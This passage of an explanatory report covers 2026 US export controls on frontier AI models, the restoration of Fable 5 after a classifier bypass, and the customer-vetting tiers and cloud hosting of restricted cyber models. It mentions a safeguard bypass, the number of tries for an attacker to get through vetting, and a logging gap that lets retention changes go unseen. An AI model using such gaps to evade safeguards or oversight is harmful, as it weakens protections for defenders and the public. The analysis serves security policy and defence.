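Part of the trouble was that the two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a bypass on how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score near the bottom on the first measure. A government could still disagree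 about where to set the threshold, but it would have to say which score it disputed.

### Approved customers on 26 June

Two weeks after the directive, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described these partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Lutnick wrote that negotiations had brought "significant progress" and that Anthropic was committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments.

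Lutnick also exempted the foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. This replaced the nationality test with a list of organisations where the test had been hardest to apply. The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. Officials apparently trusted a short list of known customers more than they trusted classifiers protecting a product that anyone could buy.

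OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol the same day, along with two smaller models. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before launch, and was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. The Associated Press reported that there were roughly 20 approved customers and that OpenAI had named none of them. The Stack's *OpenAI releases "our strongest model yet"* cites a Bloomberg report that these customers got access through Amazon Bedrock, while OpenAI's post mentions its own API and its programming tool Codex.

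Accounts differ on how much power officials had over the list. OpenAI said only that it had shared the participants with the government, which could mean it just notified officials. The Next Web (2026), again citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer. If so, officials could veto individual sales of a commercial product, under an order that described the whole process as voluntary and before the framework for it existed. The government had also just forced OpenAI's main competitor to withdraw two models, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

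OpenAI rated Sol below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working exploit on its own. But OpenAI also reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on another exploit test while producing about a third as much text, so officials who were worried about Mythos could reasonably worry about Sol too.

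OpenAI accepted the preview as a short-term step and the quickest way to a wide release, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. But it said this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, security teams and foreign partners. OpenAI obviously wanted to sell its product, but its point about security teams is a good one, because a preview meant to give defenders a head start does little for them if only 20 organisations take part. General release apparently came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview opened.

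### How Fable came back

Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own services. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement meant more interruptions for customers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, one part of Commerce thought highly of the old safeguards, though another part had treated their weakness as a national security emergency.

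The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter aimed at one technique. The filter alone probably doesn't explain why the controls ended, since Lutnick had already stressed cooperation in his letter of 26 June. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, computing capacity for government research, and staff to work alongside government testers. It had already been doing some of this for nearly two years.

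Both companies accepted some role for the government. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with clear and transparent rules, and that the June directive met none of those standards. OpenAI wanted a process that developers could follow from one release to the next. In June, developers could not find out beforehand what would get a model suspended.

### Foreign banks, regulators and infrastructure operators

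Foreign institutions had been at a disadvantage since April. The best-known organisations approved to use Mythos Preview were American. Anthropic later acknowledged that the first group included few organisations from the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors.

A foreign bank outside the program still benefited when an approved company fixed a flaw in a widely used operating system, because any bank running that system could install the fix. But it couldn't use the model to search its own software for flaws, and its regulator couldn't test what the model might do to the country's payment systems.

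The 2 June expansion to more than 15 countries was supposed to reduce this gap. Anthropic did not name the countries or organisations in its announcement, so outsiders can't tell how many foreign banks or regulators were included. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, and some may still have been waiting when the directive arrived ten days after the expansion.

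Several reports in the spring said that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos. Anthropic's announcement says the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with the US government, among others. That is consistent with officials resisting the plan and then giving way, but also with officials helping to shape it from the start. The June directive is consistent with opposition in the spring, but it concerned different models and a specific report, so it can't confirm that opposition.

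As written, the directive affected foreign institutions most, but in practice everyone lost the new models at the same time. Anthropic's other models were unaffected, so foreign partners who already had Mythos Preview should have been able to keep using it. The ban even covered a friendly government's experts. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but most of its staff were foreign nationals and would have been barred from using the model afterwards.

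When access resumed on 26 June, only US organisations got Mythos 5 back. On 1 July, a bank in Frankfurt could use Fable 5 again, with its safeguards, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on extending Mythos 5 to more domestic and international partners. By then no licence was required, but the government still helped decide, by agreement with Anthropic, who got the highest tier of access.

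How long this lasted is unclear. In late 2026 Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass its own verification programs, and its product page doesn't mention government approval. Anthropic's June commitments concerned testing models before release more than choosing customers, so the government's role may have shifted toward testing. The June order also directs US federal agencies to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

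### The vetting framework by December 2026

The administration had until 1 August to turn the order into a working procedure, and on 3 August an official said it had met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House wouldn't say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

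Officials went through the finished version of the framework with industry staff on 4 August. People briefed on those meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but defines neither condition clearly. It excludes models whose weights anyone can download, though Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering adding them. Unless they are added, a developer could publish the weights of a model as capable as those the framework covers without any review.

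Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports smaller developers' fear that a few dominant companies are shaping the rules, and that customers will come to prefer closed models with the government's approval. Secrecy makes this worse because companies excluded from the discussions can't prepare for a test they haven't seen. Foreign governments and companies have a similar problem. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear which trusted partners would get early access and whether any would be foreign. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

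The administration then turned to companies' internal controls. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page voluntary accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord's reliance on "self-policing" with the government scrutiny set up by the June order. On 4 October, Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by the start of February 2027. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes Clayton as wanting the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat". The task force is considering making incident reports compulsory. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter extends this to attempts to bypass safeguards.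 Such a rule would have required Anthropic itself to report a bypass like Amazon's.

On 3 December, task force members met the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they set. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and it will aim for an independent board committee to have reviewed its compliance. These deadlines cover how companies supervise their own models. Developers and the voluntary framework still determine who the early customers are.

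## How customers are vetted and what they must agree to

Anthropic and OpenAI each run an ongoing trusted access program that vets security professionals and then loosens the cyber safeguards on their accounts. Applicants prove who they are, describe their work, promise to take certain security measures and accept extra contract terms. The developer then assigns each successful applicant to a tier, which determines what the safeguards will still block.

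Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (CVP) took its present form on 6 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, it combines Project Glasswing with an older version of the CVP, which gave vetted teams looser safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of Daybreak, a suite of security products.

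### An applicant's path through Anthropic's program

A hypothetical penetration-testing firm has 20 employees, and its clients pay it to attack their networks and report weaknesses. According to Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), anyone can use the generally available models without approval for everyday secure programming, such as reviewing code, patching known flaws and sorting security alerts. But this firm also writes exploits and runs authorised attacks, which Anthropic's safeguards may block for ordinary customers.

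An administrator applies through an online portal for the whole firm. The administrator needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie with a phone. The firm gives its legal name, address and business registration number, and describes what its team does and how it will use Claude. These checks make it harder to apply under a false name, but criminals who have registered a company could still pass them.

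The firm wants Red Team Access, the middle tier, so it must also show that it does this kind of work. An established testing firm needs only one proof in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such a proof has to provide four things:

- a business registration at least one year old
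- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check for itself, such as an entry in a public registry. It says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Most of this evidence shows competence better than honesty. A skilled attacker can pass a certification exam, or report a flaw and get credit for it. The age of the business and the client reference are harder to fake at short notice, so they probably deter opportunists more than state-backed groups, which can set up front companies years ahead.

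Anthropic can also turn away applicants it believes are genuine. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists considerations such as whether the organisation's main business is defensive, whether the capabilities might reach other people, and whether someone could force the organisation to give up its access. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because the capabilities are more likely to be passed on or put to other uses.

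The three tiers differ in the work they permit and in the precautions they demand:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
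| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days; stricter rules from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The Red Team controls plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
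| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers include the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Former Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already use, while Anthropic and the US government jointly review new applicants. Running a power station doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access, and Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to need only Defense Access.

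If the imaginary firm qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that tier while Anthropic considers the rest of its application. If Anthropic rejects it, the firm can reapply after seven days.

Once a firm that uses Anthropic's developer console is approved, an administrator must assign the tier to a separate workspace and add the people who need it before they get access. For the two higher tiers, those people must belong to the team named in the application. Every administrator counts towards the user limit, and if the firm exceeds it, all its workspaces lose access until the number comes back down. These rules reduce the risk that one approval will give thousands of employees at a large company access. Defense Access has no user limit, and on Anthropic's Team plan it automatically covers every user.

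### Logins and keys

Multi-factor login requires a second proof besides a password, often a short code. A criminal who lures an employee to a fake login page can collect both and enter them on the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant methods, such as passkeys and physical security keys, use a cryptographic secret that works only with the genuine site, so the fake page collects nothing useful. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login too.

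On the same date, Defense Access will stop accepting API keys. Until then, a key must expire within seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. Anthropic's console already requires Red Team and Specialized workspaces to turn off API keys.

Anthropic recommends replacing the keys with Workload Identity Federation. *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the customer's own identity system verifies a program, which then receives short-lived credentials with limited permissions. The customer no longer has a permanent key that an employee could accidentally paste into a shared file.

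Applicants attest to their security controls, so Anthropic largely takes their word. Its software can enforce some of the rules by keeping a console workspace inactive until its settings comply. But software can't verify that a firm has run background checks on its testers, so Anthropic would have to ask for documents or trust the firm.

### Serving the firm's own clients

Approval for any tier covers only internal use, meaning work on the applicant's own code, products and infrastructure. Independent bug hunting also counts as internal if the researcher follows the program's rules and isn't working for a client. The imaginary firm is paid to work on other companies' networks, so it needs a second approval for external use.

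A firm that serves clients would normally apply as a managed service. Its own staff use Claude, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed, such as a report or a patch. The client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. The firm has to explain how the service runs, name a security contact, have a company officer sign off and, according to the October guide, make six security commitments. It has to apply separately for each service, and it can be removed from the program for serving clients without approval.

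The rules for products are stricter because customers operate them directly. In October, Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for any products. By December it was accepting applications for "constrained" products for Defense Access, such as a scanner whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It still had no approval route for products that let customers write their own prompts, which could allow people Anthropic had never checked to instruct the model.

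### Monitoring and withdrawal

Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and election interference. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, though some are exempt. By default, people review requests that its automated systems flag. Monitoring can catch problems that arise after the initial check, such as an employee turning dishonest or a thief taking over an account.

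If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at any time at its sole discretion. An organisation that loses access can still use the generally available models, but if it relies on the advanced abilities to serve its clients, the loss could halt part of its business.

### Anthropic's test of the tiers

Anthropic tested how much each tier's safeguards restrict Claude Opus 5.5. It used CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a cyber operation with several stages. The model attempted each challenge five times, for a total of 50 trials per tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* gives the results:

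| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The model succeeded 67.6% of the time without safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). That is nearly the same as the 68% it achieved under Red Team Access. Anthropic said the results made it confident that it could safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders.

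The results partly support that confidence for Defense Access. Members can get help with malware and vulnerabilities, but the safeguards usually stop them from using the model to carry out a whole attack. Four trials (8%) weren't blocked, and all four succeeded. The published results don't show whether those four came from one challenge or several. If they all came from one, the safeguards may have a gap that an attacker could exploit repeatedly.

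Under Red Team Access, the classifiers blocked nothing in this test. This is partly by design, because professional testers need to carry out attacks. Help Net Security reports that real-time blocks still apply to some actions, such as deploying ransomware, but the ten challenges evidently didn't trigger them. Protection against the kind of attack in the benchmark therefore depends on whom Anthropic approves and whether it notices misuse afterwards.

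The test has limits even as a measure of blocking. Anthropic ran it itself and used only ten challenges, and running each one five times adds less information than 50 different challenges would. The reported results don't cover users who disguise a harmful request or break it into innocent-looking parts, although the Amazon researchers' work on Fable in June showed that the right prompt can get past a classifier. The results also don't measure how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate defensive work, which Anthropic admits still happens in every tier.

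The test also can't show whether the vetting works, because Anthropic chose the access level for each trial and nobody had to apply. To test the vetting, Anthropic could send trial applicants through the normal review, some of them with front companies or forged documents, and count how many got in. It would also need to know how many honest applicants its reviewers turned away.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

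OpenAI introduced two access tiers in August 2026. According to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*, Daybreak Blue is for authorised defensive work and Daybreak Red allows offensive work. Individuals can apply for Blue but not Red, though OpenAI says some have Red access as an exception.

Anthropic offers the same models in all three tiers and changes only the safeguards, but OpenAI also varies the models. Blue members get fewer refusals from general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for them. Red members get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra as well, and can use the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. An independent researcher can therefore use Mythos 5.2 with looser safeguards through Anthropic's program, but can use GPT-6.2 Astra only with its standard safeguards through OpenAI's.

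Approval alone doesn't loosen the safeguards at OpenAI either. An administrator has to enable Daybreak for the right employees or projects. Even then, it is off by default in the Codex programming app, so routine work stays under the standard safeguards unless the user switches it on.

OpenAI has tightened its login rules for individuals in stages. Its *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced a setting that disables passwords, shortens login sessions and prevents account recovery by email or text message. From 1 June, individuals using the most capable and permissive models had to turn it on, but they could still use a passkey stored in software. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that from 1 September, individual members needed a hardware-backed passkey or would go back to standard access. OpenAI's setup guide gives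 existing individual users until 1 October, so they apparently got an extra month.

A software passkey may sync between someone's phone and computer through an online account, so a criminal who takes over that account might get the passkey too. The secret on a qualifying hardware key can't leave the device. To verify that a key qualifies, OpenAI requires it to have a current certificate for FIDO2, an industry standard for secure logins, and checks signed information from the key about its model. Users who remove their only qualifying key can lose their approval and may have to verify their identity again.

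This rule makes remote account theft much harder, but it doesn't stop an approved member from deliberately letting someone else use the account. When OpenAI announced the first login requirement in April, it also let organisations attest that their single sign-on system used phishing-resistant authentication, instead of meeting the automatically checked requirement that applied to individual researchers.

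The contract for organisations, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, puts much of the legal risk on the customer. The customer guarantees that its application is accurate and must tell OpenAI about any significant changes. It may give access only to its own staff who need it, and it must report suspected unauthorised use immediately. If someone misuses the customer's credentials in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the liability limits in its main contract don't apply. Governments are exempt if the law prevents them from agreeing to this.

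These terms give honest companies a strong reason to guard their accounts, but they are unlikely to deter a criminal group, which would have little intention of paying. OpenAI acknowledges on its application form that its checks can't prevent all misuse, but says they considerably reduce the risk when combined with its other safeguards.

### How widely to open access

In 2025, policy researchers called this kind of scheme "differential access", in which developers shape access to AI hacking abilities to give defenders an advantage over attackers. They proposed three approaches, which developers would choose among based on how capable the model is, how important each defender is to the security of others, and how safely that defender could use the model.

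The Promote Access approach suits lower-risk abilities. The developer makes these abilities widely available and may subsidise important defenders or help them adopt the tools. This reaches the most people and encourages new uses, but attackers also benefit and the developer has little oversight.

Manage Access is for medium-risk abilities. The developer checks applicants, gives different groups different permissions and monitors what they do. More defenders can benefit than under a tighter policy, but the checks take time and staff, and organisations with few resources may fall further behind.

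Deny by Default gives access only to a few carefully chosen defenders. It is for the most dangerous abilities, such as those that would let a small criminal group operate like a state. The danger of this approach is that a hostile government may develop or steal a similar model before most defenders have used one.

Project Glasswing began close to Deny by Default. Anthropic's present program is mostly Manage Access, though Specialized Access remains near the restrictive end. Anthropic is stricter with individuals than the researchers' example, in which security researchers and small firms could develop proof-of-concept exploits. Anthropic allows exploit development only at Red Team Access and above, which individuals can't get.

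Widening access means vetting more applicants, and vetting can both admit malicious users and reject legitimate ones. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 10 of them malicious, and vetting rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the others. It would admit 891 legitimate applicants, but it would also admit one malicious applicant and reject 99 legitimate ones. The percentages are invented, as neither company gives error rates in its program guides.

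Only one of the 892 approved applicants is malicious, but 99 of the 108 rejected applicants (about 92%) are legitimate. Because most applicants are legitimate, even a modest error rate leads to many more rejections of legitimate applicants than of malicious ones.

If 100,000 people apply and everything else stays the same, 100 malicious applicants pass, along with 89,100 legitimate ones. The proportion hasn't changed, but 100 times as many attackers have access. The much larger number of defenders might make up for this in everyday crime, but the number of attackers matters more for an attack that could shut down a power grid, since one attacker could be enough.

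This is a good reason to use tiers. Developers can admit many people to a tier where safeguards still stop most attacks, and far fewer to a tier where they don't. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access and its longer reviews for the higher tiers are consistent with this approach.

The error rate may also change as people learn how the system works. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which helps honest applicants correct mistakes but also gives attackers more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, a malicious applicant would have about a 52% chance of passing at least once in seven attempts. Reviewers can reduce that chance by recognising returning applicants, but this is harder when someone returns with a different company.

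Some of OpenAI's applicants have reported rejections that look wrongful. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, an applicant complained of being rejected after passing the identity check by Persona, an outside verification company. The applicant was told that OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals at the time and couldn't explain the decision. In another thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a previously approved user lost access in July 2026 when their paid plan lapsed, then got stuck trying to verify again. These are individual complaints, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had a good reason for either decision.

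OpenAI has since allowed another attempt in some cases, but its support staff still can't overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also admitted that its verification process had a technical fault. It removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply, but doesn't say how many accounts were involved or what went wrong. Since it responded by removing access, the fault may have let people in without a proper check.

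### Small defenders and independent researchers

Security firms have long complained that safeguards hold back defenders while criminals use whatever tools they can get. SecurityBrief quotes Mark Lambert, chief product officer of the security company ArmorCode, as saying that attackers have "never waited for permission" to use powerful AI, while defenders have had to use models that couldn't fully reason through a real attack. His comment was partly promotional, since he was announcing that ArmorCode had joined Anthropic's program, but many of those excluded from the program have more reason to object than he does.

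Neither company lets individuals apply for the tier meant for exploit development, though many independent researchers do that work. An experienced researcher could form a company, but Anthropic requires small testing firms to have been registered for at least a year and to have two certified testers. A researcher who works alone can't meet the second requirement, although a recent CVE credit in the company's name might be another way to qualify.

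A small organisation, such as a rural hospital or water utility, may be easy to attack and have no security specialist to use a powerful model. Even if it qualified for Defense Access, it would need someone to set up the login system, control access and check the results. It may also run software from outside suppliers whose source code it can't see, so it couldn't search that code for flaws itself.

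Anthropic is trying to give more people the results of Claude Mythos 5's work without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users can steer a model towards harmful tasks. Users have much less opportunity to do so if a product returns only a patch or a security alert. Anthropic therefore announced that it was working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into tools that hospitals and utilities already use. It also promised $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software.

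This works well for a hospital that wants a supplier to find and fix flaws. It is less useful to an independent researcher studying an unfamiliar kind of attack, because they can't explore freely with a product built for a defined task. Claude Security, for example, scans only code that the customer owns, so the researcher couldn't use it to study other people's software.

Anthropic has also widened direct access. In April, only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic planned to offer Mythos-class capabilities to many more organisations for specific defensive tasks, and in October it opened them to Defense Access members, including individuals. An individual open-source maintainer with a paid plan can now apply to use Mythos 5.2, but would face more safeguards than the organisations that could use Mythos Preview in April.

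OpenAI has put more emphasis on cost. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that OpenAI has committed $1 billion and that Daybreak applicants must share extended personal information. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidised access, but doesn't guarantee them funding or a model. Credits can help a charity that couldn't otherwise afford the service, but not a researcher who fails the identity check or lives in a region where OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak.

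## How a restricted model runs on a third-party cloud

When a customer uses a restricted model through another company's cloud, the developer decides who gets access, but the cloud host does many of the checks and often runs the model. What the developer can see afterwards depends on the cloud. On Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic doesn't see customers' prompts. Google Cloud requires customers to share their data with Anthropic to use Mythos 5. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic runs Mythos on its own infrastructure, while Microsoft handles logins and billing.

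### One request on Amazon Bedrock

Suppose an engineer at an approved bank wants Mythos to look for flaws in the bank's payment software, and the bank uses the model through Bedrock. The request passes through seven stages:

1. The engineer's program logs in with an AWS credential. The bank controls this stage, because it decides which people and programs get credentials.
2. AWS checks that the bank's account may call the model. Anthropic decides which accounts qualify, and AWS enforces the decision.
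3. Bedrock's interface compares the bank's data retention setting with the minimum for that model and rejects the request if the setting is too low. The bank chooses the setting, but the developer's policy determines the minimum.
4. The request reaches servers that hold a copy of the weights. AWS controls these servers.
5. Classifiers examine the prompt and the answer. Anthropic decides what its safeguards should block, but on Bedrock they presumably run on AWS's machines, since AWS doesn't pass prompts to Anthropic.
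6. The answer goes back to the bank, which decides what to do with it.
7. AWS keeps whatever records the model's retention rules require, and the bank can keep its own. Anthropic gets neither.

The second stage requires Anthropic's and Amazon's systems to identify the same customer. Under the rules Anthropic published in October 2026, the bank enters its 12-digit AWS account number in Anthropic's verification portal and proves that it controls the account by creating a role in it. An administrator then turns on the approved access level. Access to Mythos on outside clouds starts about five business days after approval. If Anthropic withdraws access, the change also has to reach AWS, so how quickly Anthropic can shut out a Bedrock customer depends partly on Amazon.

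For the third stage, AWS's *Data retention* defines four settings, from least to most permissive. Under "none", AWS stores no prompts or answers. Under "default", it follows the model's own policy, which may let AWS keep them. The "aws_review" setting also lets AWS staff read them if the developer requires human review. The "provider_data_share" setting lets AWS pass them to the developer, but AWS says it no longer does this.

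The bank can choose a setting for its whole account in a region or for a single project, and the project's setting takes priority. It could therefore set the account to "none" and allow review only in the project that uses Fable. Even in a project that allows review, AWS keeps nothing from models that work under "none", such as Claude Opus 4.8.

AWS logs the bank's account activity in a service called CloudTrail, but the interface that serves Mythos and Fable writes to CloudTrail under a different source name from the rest of Bedrock. InfoQ warned in June that alarms set only for the usual source would not go off if someone changed the retention setting.

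### Who can reach the weights on Bedrock

AWS runs its copy of Anthropic's models in deployment accounts that Anthropic can't access. AWS says Anthropic therefore can't read the logs or customers' prompts and answers.

AWS also says that Bedrock has a "zero operator access" design for customers' data, meaning that its own staff can't normally read prompts either. AWS makes exceptions for abuse detection on certain models and for suspected child sexual abuse material. This promise about customers' data doesn't establish which Bedrock engineers could reach the model's weights. That risk also depends on how AWS encrypts the weights while the model is running.

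This arrangement appeals to the bank because it already trusts Amazon with its data and doesn't have to trust a second company. Anthropic, however, has its most valuable files on machines it can't inspect and has to rely on AWS to notice misuse.

### From one region to GovCloud

In April 2026, Anthropic and AWS limited the first Mythos release on AWS, Mythos Preview, to the Northern Virginia region. AWS account teams contacted the organisations on the allow-list. Bedrock can route requests for some models to other regions, but not for Mythos Preview, according to AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview*. Each region has its own deployment account, so using a single region also reduced the number of places that needed a copy of the weights. AWS has since added Melbourne for Mythos Preview. It launched Mythos 5 only in Northern Virginia.

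Some other controls were looser than they are now. AWS's instructions for Mythos Preview told customers to create a long-term API key, which a thief could use for much longer than the seven-day keys that Anthropic's verification program later required. According to an April version of AWS's documentation, AWS detected abuse automatically, with no human review of prompts or answers, though it might share classifier statistics with developers. Mythos Preview's classifiers monitored cyber requests without blocking them, so they were useful only if someone followed up on what they flagged. Unless the partners' contracts provided for more, Anthropic would have had statistics from Bedrock but no prompts or answers to examine.

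On 30 November 2026, Mythos became available in AWS GovCloud (US), a separate part of Amazon's cloud for American government work. Approved public sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 there through Bedrock, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). These teams apply through the same Cyber Verification Program as other applicants.

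GovCloud is the first region where approved customers can use Mythos for work covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US export rules for military technology. An AWS executive said that US citizens operate the infrastructure. In June, the Commerce Department tried to restrict Anthropic's models by the nationality of their users, which proved almost impossible on a hosted service. A host can apply a nationality rule to its own staff much more easily, because it knows who they are. The rule reduces the number of people who could interfere with the servers, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest employee at a customer agency. Opening another region also means keeping the weights in another place.

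### Google Cloud

Google also began with a small group. On 7 April, Google Cloud vice president Gerstenhaber announced a private preview for selected customers but didn't say how many there were (*Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026).

Google now sells Claude in two forms. In the version described in Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google operates the service and sets the rules for customers' data, so the weights must be on servers Google runs. In the other, Anthropic manages the service and processes the data. Google's documentation for Claude is less specific than AWS's about which of the cloud provider's staff can reach the model's files.

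A customer sends requests to the Google-managed version through a project, the unit Google uses for permissions and billing. The customer decides which employees and programs in the project may call models. According to Google Cloud's *Request predictions with Claude models*, Google also blocks customers whose billing goes through a reseller that Anthropic has prohibited. This closes off one way for resellers to sell access without Anthropic's approval.

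For the most capable models, an authorised employee has to accept Google's Advanced AI Safety Addendum once for each project. A member of Anthropic's verification program must then turn on data sharing with Anthropic for every model and location it uses. If a model requires data sharing and the customer hasn't enabled it for that developer, Google Cloud rejects the request.

In late November, customers still had to share data with Anthropic to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Google Cloud, because Anthropic required it, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Google keeps logs of every prompt and response for up to 30 days. Both companies run automated tools on the logs, and authorised Google employees may examine the prompts the tools flag.

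Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a somewhat different account, saying that data retained through Google's service stays in Google's cloud. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic's tools examine the data there without exporting it, but one of the pages may be out of date. A customer with strict confidentiality duties would need a contract that specifies whether the data can leave Google's cloud.

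Newer Claude models don't run on Google's single-region endpoints, so a customer can ask for requests to be processed in the United States or the European Union but can't name a particular region. Google leaves the customer's own logging off by default. Anthropic recommends keeping at least 30 days of logs, and a customer that doesn't may have little to investigate after an incident.

### Microsoft Foundry

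Microsoft Foundry offers Claude under two hosting options, on Azure or on Anthropic's infrastructure, and Anthropic operates the model in both. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models can run on Azure. Mythos and Fable run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. A bank that buys access to Mythos through Foundry therefore logs in and pays through Microsoft, but its prompts go to Anthropic, and Microsoft doesn't need a copy of the weights.

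This differs from Microsoft's usual practice. For many other companies' models in its catalogue, Microsoft hosts the model and acts as the data processor, the legal term for a company that handles data on a customer's behalf. For Claude, Anthropic is the data processor. This division confused at least one customer, Meyer (2026), who asked in *Clarification Need*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, whether Anthropic's policy or its contract with Microsoft determined what data Anthropic kept.

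Mythos customers on Foundry log in with tokens from Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. The tokens typically expire after an hour, and an administrator can tie them to individual staff and their roles. Other Claude models also accept API keys, which are easier to copy and share.

European customers objected to where the service was located. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Foundry had no European data zone for Claude, and that Anthropic's safety staff could receive flagged content even from models running on Azure. A consultant wrote on Reddit that a large Dutch bank he worked with had banned Claude through Foundry for this reason. By late November, Anthropic was storing flagged content from Azure-hosted models on Azure, although its staff could still review it. This doesn't help customers using Mythos, which runs outside Azure and has no option to keep processing within one geographic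 zone.

### Why the same model gets different monitoring

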